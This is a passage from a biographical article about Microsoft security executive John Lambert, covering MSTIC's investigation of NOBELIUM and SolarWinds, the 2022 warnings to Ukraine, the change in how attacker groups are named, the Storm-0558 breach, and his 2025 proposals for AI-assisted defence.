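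The first discovery came from FireEye, a security company later called Mandiant, not from MSTIC. In late November 2020 a FireEye analyst noticed that an employee's account had signed in from a device the employee had not registered. That evening Charles Carmakal of FireEye telephoned Dan Taylor, who led Microsoft's incident response team. Taylor's colleague Roberto Bamberger recognised a detail from an investigation into a government-backed attack on another customer about a year earlier. Lambert dates the joint work to early November, but Bamberger remembers late November and is probably right.

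MSTIC became the centre of a response that 50 to 100 more Microsoft specialists joined with every meeting. Investigators usually find further victims by taking an address or file name from one break-in and searching for it elsewhere. This failed against NOBELIUM because the group changed such details for each victim. If it was copying email from 20 people, it might use 20 different addresses. "Malware was named different things", Lambert said, and the group cleaned up after itself on each machine.

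The investigators had to look for subtler signs. One theory was that the attackers had stolen a signing key from the server that vouches for a company's users when they log in to cloud services. With that key they could forge those users' login passes, known as tokens. The analysts noticed that more than one forged token was valid for exactly 40 hours. They searched for other tokens with that lifetime, found more victims and warned them. They also found further signs to search for in each new case.

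Investigators traced the intrusion from the signing servers to stealthy malware and then to the servers running SolarWinds. FireEye engineers saw one SolarWinds file start a suspicious process. They decompiled the file into more than 50,000 lines of code and found the malicious code hidden in it. Lambert credited FireEye with this "crucial breakthrough", while the article under his byline credits engineers from both companies.

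The team's record in this case is mixed. The attackers had been active for over a year when another company's analyst noticed them, although Microsoft had seen at least one of their techniques before. Once MSTIC knew what to look for, it could search across many customers at once, which FireEye could not do alone. The case also illustrated Lambert's graphs. SolarWinds software ran in highly privileged parts of its customers' networks, so the attackers could skip most of the path and start near the end. Lambert's own role is harder to determine, because in the published accounts he explains the attack and its scale, while the analysts describe the investigation.

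### Warnings to Ukraine, 2022

In January 2022 MSTIC found malware on more than a dozen Ukrainian networks. The malware deleted files and left computers unable to start. Microsoft's *An overview of Russia's cyberattack activity in Ukraine* (2022) reports that the company alerted the government and then set up a secure line to Ukrainian cyber officials.

On 23 February, hours before the Russian invasion, MSTIC detected another destructive program, which it named FoxBlade. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine* that the company told the Ukrainian government immediately and updated its antivirus software to recognise FoxBlade within three hours. The update came too late for some victims. The attackers had prepared carefully for each network, and FoxBlade destroyed about 300 systems at more than a dozen organisations. Smith did not say how many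 computers the update protected.

The warnings continued daily after the invasion. Lambert told Globes that his colleagues had expected to reach perhaps 10% of the threatened organisations in the middle of a war, but they reached about 90%. Microsoft also scanned the Ukrainian government's network from outside for weaknesses an attacker could see, and the government fixed them. The fixes mattered because many of the Russian groups were using old flaws that already had patches.

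The Microsoft report counts 237 events between December 2021 and March 2022, including reconnaissance and the preparation of tools, although Globes writes of more than 237 "cyberattack campaigns" against Ukraine. Microsoft's report counts nearly 40 destructive attacks between 23 February and 8 April. Outside experts criticised a Microsoft report on cyberwarfare and disinformation in the war for making bold claims with little data, and CyberScoop pointed out that the company could profit from presenting itself as a bulwark against Russia. Christopher Paul of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called the report's source citations "thin to nonexistent", according to SC Media's *Microsoft cyberwar report amid Russia-Ukraine conflict criticized*.

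Lambert told Globes in September 2022 that people who had expected cyberattacks to play an important part in a Russian victory were wrong. He said a cyberattack can give an advantage in the right situation, "but it won't capture land". He also mentioned Russian attacks on security cameras, which could show the attackers what was happening in the street.

The first six months of the war fit this view but do not show why cyberattacks achieved so little. Lambert pointed both to the attackers' limits and to the help Ukraine received from Microsoft and others. If the help was the main reason, the same attacks could do more harm to a country that received less of it. In its April report, Microsoft was more cautious than Lambert, saying that it could not judge the wider strategic effect and could not see all the attacks. It did not see one of the most disruptive. On the day of the invasion, according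 to reports by others that Microsoft cites, Russian military intelligence attacked the satellite company Viasat and cut off broadband for tens of thousands of people in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

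## Corporate vice president and Security Fellow, from 2022

In 2022 Microsoft put Lambert, who already ran the team that tracked attackers, in charge of its security research as well.

### The reorganisation under Charlie Bell

Charlie Bell, a senior Amazon cloud executive, joined Microsoft in 2021 to run its security business, where he found the work split between divisions. As he told investors in Microsoft's *Barclays Global Tech Conference* (2024), the teams behind Defender, which protects computers and other devices, belonged to the productivity division, while the cloud division was building Sentinel, which gathers security records from across an organisation. Bell brought the teams together so they would share their research, threat intelligence and data.

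As part of this change, Bell put MSTIC and the company's security research units under Lambert. He explained why in Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Security Chief Looks to AI to Fight Hackers*. Attackers could come from any angle, he said, and Microsoft's one advantage was that "we could see all of it". An intruder may start on a laptop, steal a password there and use it to get into a cloud service, so researchers who study only laptops or only cloud services see only part of the attack.

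The sources differ on when Lambert changed jobs. Globes wrote on 1 September 2022 that he had held the MSTIC post until June and was now global head of threat intelligence and security research, with hundreds of staff. His RSA Conference biography dates the new post from September. Most likely he moved over the summer and formally started the new post in September. He kept MSTIC within his organisation. Michael Howard, the co-author of *Writing Secure Code*, said of his own new job in The BlueHat Podcast's *Michael Howard on Secure by Design vs Secure by Default* (2024) that he had joined "John Lambert's team working in Mystic".

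Lambert also wanted the group to talk more in public. Sherrod DeGrippo, who joined around the beginning of 2023, recalled in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *A Farewell from Sherrod* (2026) that he told her at the start to create and host a new podcast. An MSTIC analyst later told her about a customer who was under attack and already knew the attackers' methods from one of the episodes.

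### Naming attackers after elements, then weather

MSTIC used to name attackers after chemical elements. Lambert told Globes that the analysts named a group once they understood its methods and aims. Until then it had a temporary label made of "DEV" and a number.

The element names were hard to use because they didn't indicate a group's country. A reader had to remember that NOBELIUM was Russian and PHOSPHORUS Iranian. The periodic table also has only 118 elements, and MSTIC was already using more than 70 code names in 2019.

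Lambert announced a new naming scheme on 18 April 2023. He wanted names that were easier to remember and organise, because customers already had more threat information than they could handle. The second word of each name gives the group's country or motive. "Blizzard" means Russia, "Typhoon" China, "Sandstorm" Iran and "Sleet" North Korea, while "Tempest" means the group is after money. The first word distinguishes groups of the same kind, so NOBELIUM became Midnight Blizzard. Groups that the analysts do not yet understand well are called "Storm" with a number.

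The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) described how one criminal group moved through the system. Analysts first tracked it as DEV-0832, then named it Vanilla Tempest as they connected more activity to it. Other companies called the group Vice Society.

Some of the criticism was about tone. In Wired, Andy Greenberg mocked names such as Pumpkin Sandstorm and Spandex Tempest and asked whether they were a sensible way to refer to people who do serious damage. A more practical problem is that each security company uses its own names. Midnight Blizzard is also called Cozy Bear and APT29, and readers of older reports need to know the name NOBELIUM too. The weather names also reflect Microsoft's view of who is behind an attack, so a name becomes wrong if the analysts change their minds about the country.

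Companies have some reason to keep separate names, since each sees different evidence and two groups that look alike may overlap only partly. In June 2025 Microsoft and its competitor CrowdStrike announced a shared guide to which of their names refer to the same attackers. They had matched more than 80 by then, and Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks planned to contribute. The companies did not agree on common names.

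### The BlueHat keynote and Storm-0558

In October 2023 Lambert gave a keynote at BlueHat, a conference where Microsoft's staff meet security researchers from outside the company. He argued that incidents are the best teachers. His career supports this, since a customer's report of an attack on Windows DNS led him to search crash reports for other attacks.

Lambert also called for "hunting until closure", which in practice means following each trace of an intruder to the next until searches turn up nothing new. Investigators should search old logs too, because an unrecognised trace may have been there for months. MSTIC had investigated NOBELIUM in much this way.

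The method depends on having kept the logs, and in a recent breach Microsoft was missing some it needed. In May and June 2023, a China-linked group that Microsoft called Storm-0558 read email from 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts, which allowed it to forge tokens. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, business and government mailboxes also accepted them.

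The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed mailbox logs that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive subscriptions. After criticism, Microsoft agreed to give more customers such logs at no extra charge. Bell had already faced a similar complaint in 2022, when Bloomberg asked him about customers annoyed that Microsoft sold flawed software and then charged for products to protect it. He answered that vulnerabilities were unavoidable and that it was easy to criticize while somebody else did the fighting.

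How the attackers got the key is still unknown. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that they had found it in a copy of a crashed system's memory on the company's internal network. Lambert had once searched the same kind of data for exploits. Microsoft said it no longer had logs that could prove the theft, and in March 2024 it acknowledged that it had not found a memory copy containing the key.

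The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, published its findings in April 2024. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It also criticised the company for taking months to correct its statement about the memory copy. The board criticised Microsoft and its leadership as a whole and did not single out Lambert.

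By then Microsoft had suffered another serious intrusion, which began in November 2023. Midnight Blizzard, the group MSTIC had hunted three years earlier, guessed the password of an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity. It then used an application with high privileges to reach the email of Microsoft executives and security staff. Some of the first messages it looked for were about what Microsoft knew of the group. The attack illustrates Lambert's 2015 argument about graphs, because a forgotten account of no value in itself was connected to some of the company's most sensitive mailboxes.

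### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft's main response was the Secure Future Initiative of November 2023. According to SecurityWeek, it promised faster patches for cloud services, better management of signing keys and safer default settings. Bell told investors that the company added areas of work after the Midnight Blizzard attack. He also said that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had told the corporate vice presidents to put security "above all else", much as Gates had told all employees in 2002. Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review.

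Part of the initiative resembles Lambert's advice from 2015. Bell said Microsoft's red team, employees who attack the company's own systems to test them, kept a graph of everything they could see and used it to plan their attacks. The company was therefore treating its whole network as a graph and "clipping the connections" it did not need. In the same talk Bell credited Lambert with the contrast between lists and graphs, but he said this approach came from watching the red team. Lambert's slogan was clearly well known at the top of the company, but it is harder to say whether it led to the programme.

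Lambert made a clearer contribution in the summer of 2024, when he hired Howard. He sent him a message on a Saturday evening that read only "When can you start working for me?" Howard moved from Azure's database group to work on security culture and education, and planned to take what he learned from MSTIC back to Azure's engineers. He told The BlueHat Podcast that new graduates, and many experienced recruits, did not know the fundamentals. He recalled asking why a program was running with full administrator rights and hearing "What's wrong with running as root?" The review board had called for a change of culture a few months before Howard's appointment, but he did not mention the board as the reason for it.

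### Four ways to represent security data

In his article *Changing the physics of cyber defense*, of 9 December 2025, Lambert argued that better data and AI could change the balance between attackers and defenders. Many defenders think that the "physics" of their work favours the attacker, who needs only one way in, and Lambert agreed that this had been true "in some ways".

Most security teams keep their records in tables and search them with database queries. Lambert wanted them to use four representations, which he called the "algebras of defense". The word suits the idea, since each representation comes with its own set of operations and makes certain questions easy to answer:

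- **Tables** suit questions about known facts, such as which accounts logged in to a server yesterday.
- **Graphs** suit questions about connections. Lambert's examples include whether someone with a given identity can reach a given part of the infrastructure, and how much an intruder could damage from a machine they have taken over.
- **Anomalies** are departures from normal behaviour, such as an accountant's login that suddenly starts opening engineering files.
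- **Vectors over time** are harder to pin down, because Lambert did not define them. In computing, a vector is a list of numbers that describes something, and similar things have similar numbers. A vector for an account might include its working hours, the number of machines it uses and the amount of data it downloads. Software could then follow how the account changes from week to week, or look for others that changed in the same way before an attack.

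The NOBELIUM investigation shows why more than one of these is useful. Once analysts knew that some forged login tokens lasted exactly 40 hours, they could search a table to find every other example. But somebody had to notice the number first, and anomaly detection might have flagged it earlier. A graph could then have shown what each forged token gave access to.

Lambert thought AI could use all four, which would give it "the same intuitions that human experts use" and let it compare far more features at once than a person can. The article is best read as a plan, because he gave no test results and wrote that Microsoft was still working on adding anomalies and vectors.

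Unusual behaviour is usually innocent, which is one difficulty with the plan. In Microsoft's conference transcript, Bell gave email as an example. Language models often misclassified harmless messages as phishing because nearly all their training examples were malicious, and security teams then wasted time on false alarms. Bell's remedy was to train the models on ordinary behaviour too, and Microsoft has a great deal of data on it.

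Lambert advised organisations to make their networks more predictable by retiring old systems, deleting unused accounts, and letting administrators log in only from specially protected machines in known places. If administrators use only three such machines, a login from a fourth is worth investigating at once, whereas it would mean very little in a network where they log in from anywhere. This advice is the most convincing part of the article because the measures help even if the AI turns out to be mediocre.

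He was also pleased that companies now regularly discussed break-ins with competitors in trusted groups, which had been taboo ten years earlier.

### Can defenders regain the advantage?

Lambert ended the article by saying that defenders could "reclaim the advantage". As in 2015, he argued that they could do this through better knowledge of their own networks.

AI may weaken this argument by letting intruders explore a network much faster. A year earlier, Bell had described how a human intruder finds a privileged account, sees that it leads to a development system, finds an application there with access to the live system, and so on. He expected language models to automate this work, which takes a lot of skilled labour. Like Lambert, he was still optimistic because the attacker starts at the edge of the network, while "We know where everything is." That is true of a well-run company, but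 many organisations lack a complete inventory, and an attacker using AI could end up knowing parts of their networks better than they do.

Ten months after Lambert's article, Microsoft published a less encouraging annual survey of threats, the 2026 Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI had compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes". Coker (2026) reported the company's warning that attackers using AI had gained the advantage over defenders. Geller (2026) noted the automation of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

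This makes Lambert's advice more urgent without refuting him, since he was writing about what defenders could achieve, not who was ahead. If an intruder needs only minutes to get from the first machine to the important ones, human analysts will often be too late, and an organisation has to remove the connections beforehand. The report describes threats moving through trusted relationships between accounts, suppliers, cloud services and AI systems, which closely resembles Lambert's graphs.

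Terrell Cox, a deputy chief information security officer, and Mike Yeh, a Microsoft lawyer, wrote the report's opening statement. Cox also wrote the accompanying article, *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*. Lambert did not sign the statement, so the report is evidence of Microsoft's view and not necessarily of his.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects much of the talk about attack speed. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a response to security companies in general rather than to Lambert, he pointed out that automated attacks go back at least to the Morris worm of 1988, and that the defences that stop even the fastest of them are not new and do not depend on AI.

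Hutchins is right that speed alone is not new, and Lambert would probably agree with him about most of the defences. But the WannaCry worm used the same method on every machine, so a single patch could block it, whereas the software Bell described would study each network and choose its next step, as a human intruder does. Removing unnecessary accounts and permissions works against both, but takes a long time in a large organisation. AI that can find the dangerous connections would help with that, even if Hutchins is right about everything else.

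### Lambert's titles and his position in 2026

Lambert had been a Distinguished Engineer, a rank for senior technical staff. By the BlueHat keynote of October 2023 he was Corporate Vice President and Security Fellow. Bell told investors in December 2024 that Lambert "runs the threat intelligence organization" and was "a fellow". Bell did not explain the term, but it appears to be a senior technical title similar to Technical Fellow, which SecurityWeek lists as Mark Russinovich's title. Lambert holds the fellow title alongside his management rank.

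The December 2025 article added Chief Technology Officer to Lambert's titles. The post was almost certainly within the security business, because Kevin Scott was chief technology officer of Microsoft as a whole. The article appeared in a series by the company's deputy chief information security officers, but it did not describe Lambert as one.

It is also the latest source for his title, and the security business has changed considerably since. In February, Ticong (2026) reported in *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface* that Hayete Gallot was replacing Bell, who moved to a role in engineering quality. In July, The Information reported that Gallot had replaced several senior executives who had reported to Bell. NDTV's *Top Microsoft Executives Replaced In Major AI Overhaul* named two of those said to have left, Joy Chik and Shawn Bice, and mentioned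 six others without names. Neither account connects Lambert with the departures.

In its programme for the Black Hat conference of August 2026, Microsoft (2026) called Tanmay Ganacharya Vice President of Microsoft Security Research and Threat Intelligence, a title very like the one Lambert held in 2022. Ganacharya may have taken over Lambert's organisation, perhaps when Lambert became a chief technology officer, or may run it under him. Microsoft has not publicly explained the arrangement, and DeGrippo did not clarify it in her farewell episode of 29 July 2026. She called Lambert "kind of a legend" and recommended his writing, but spoke of him only as her first boss at the company.
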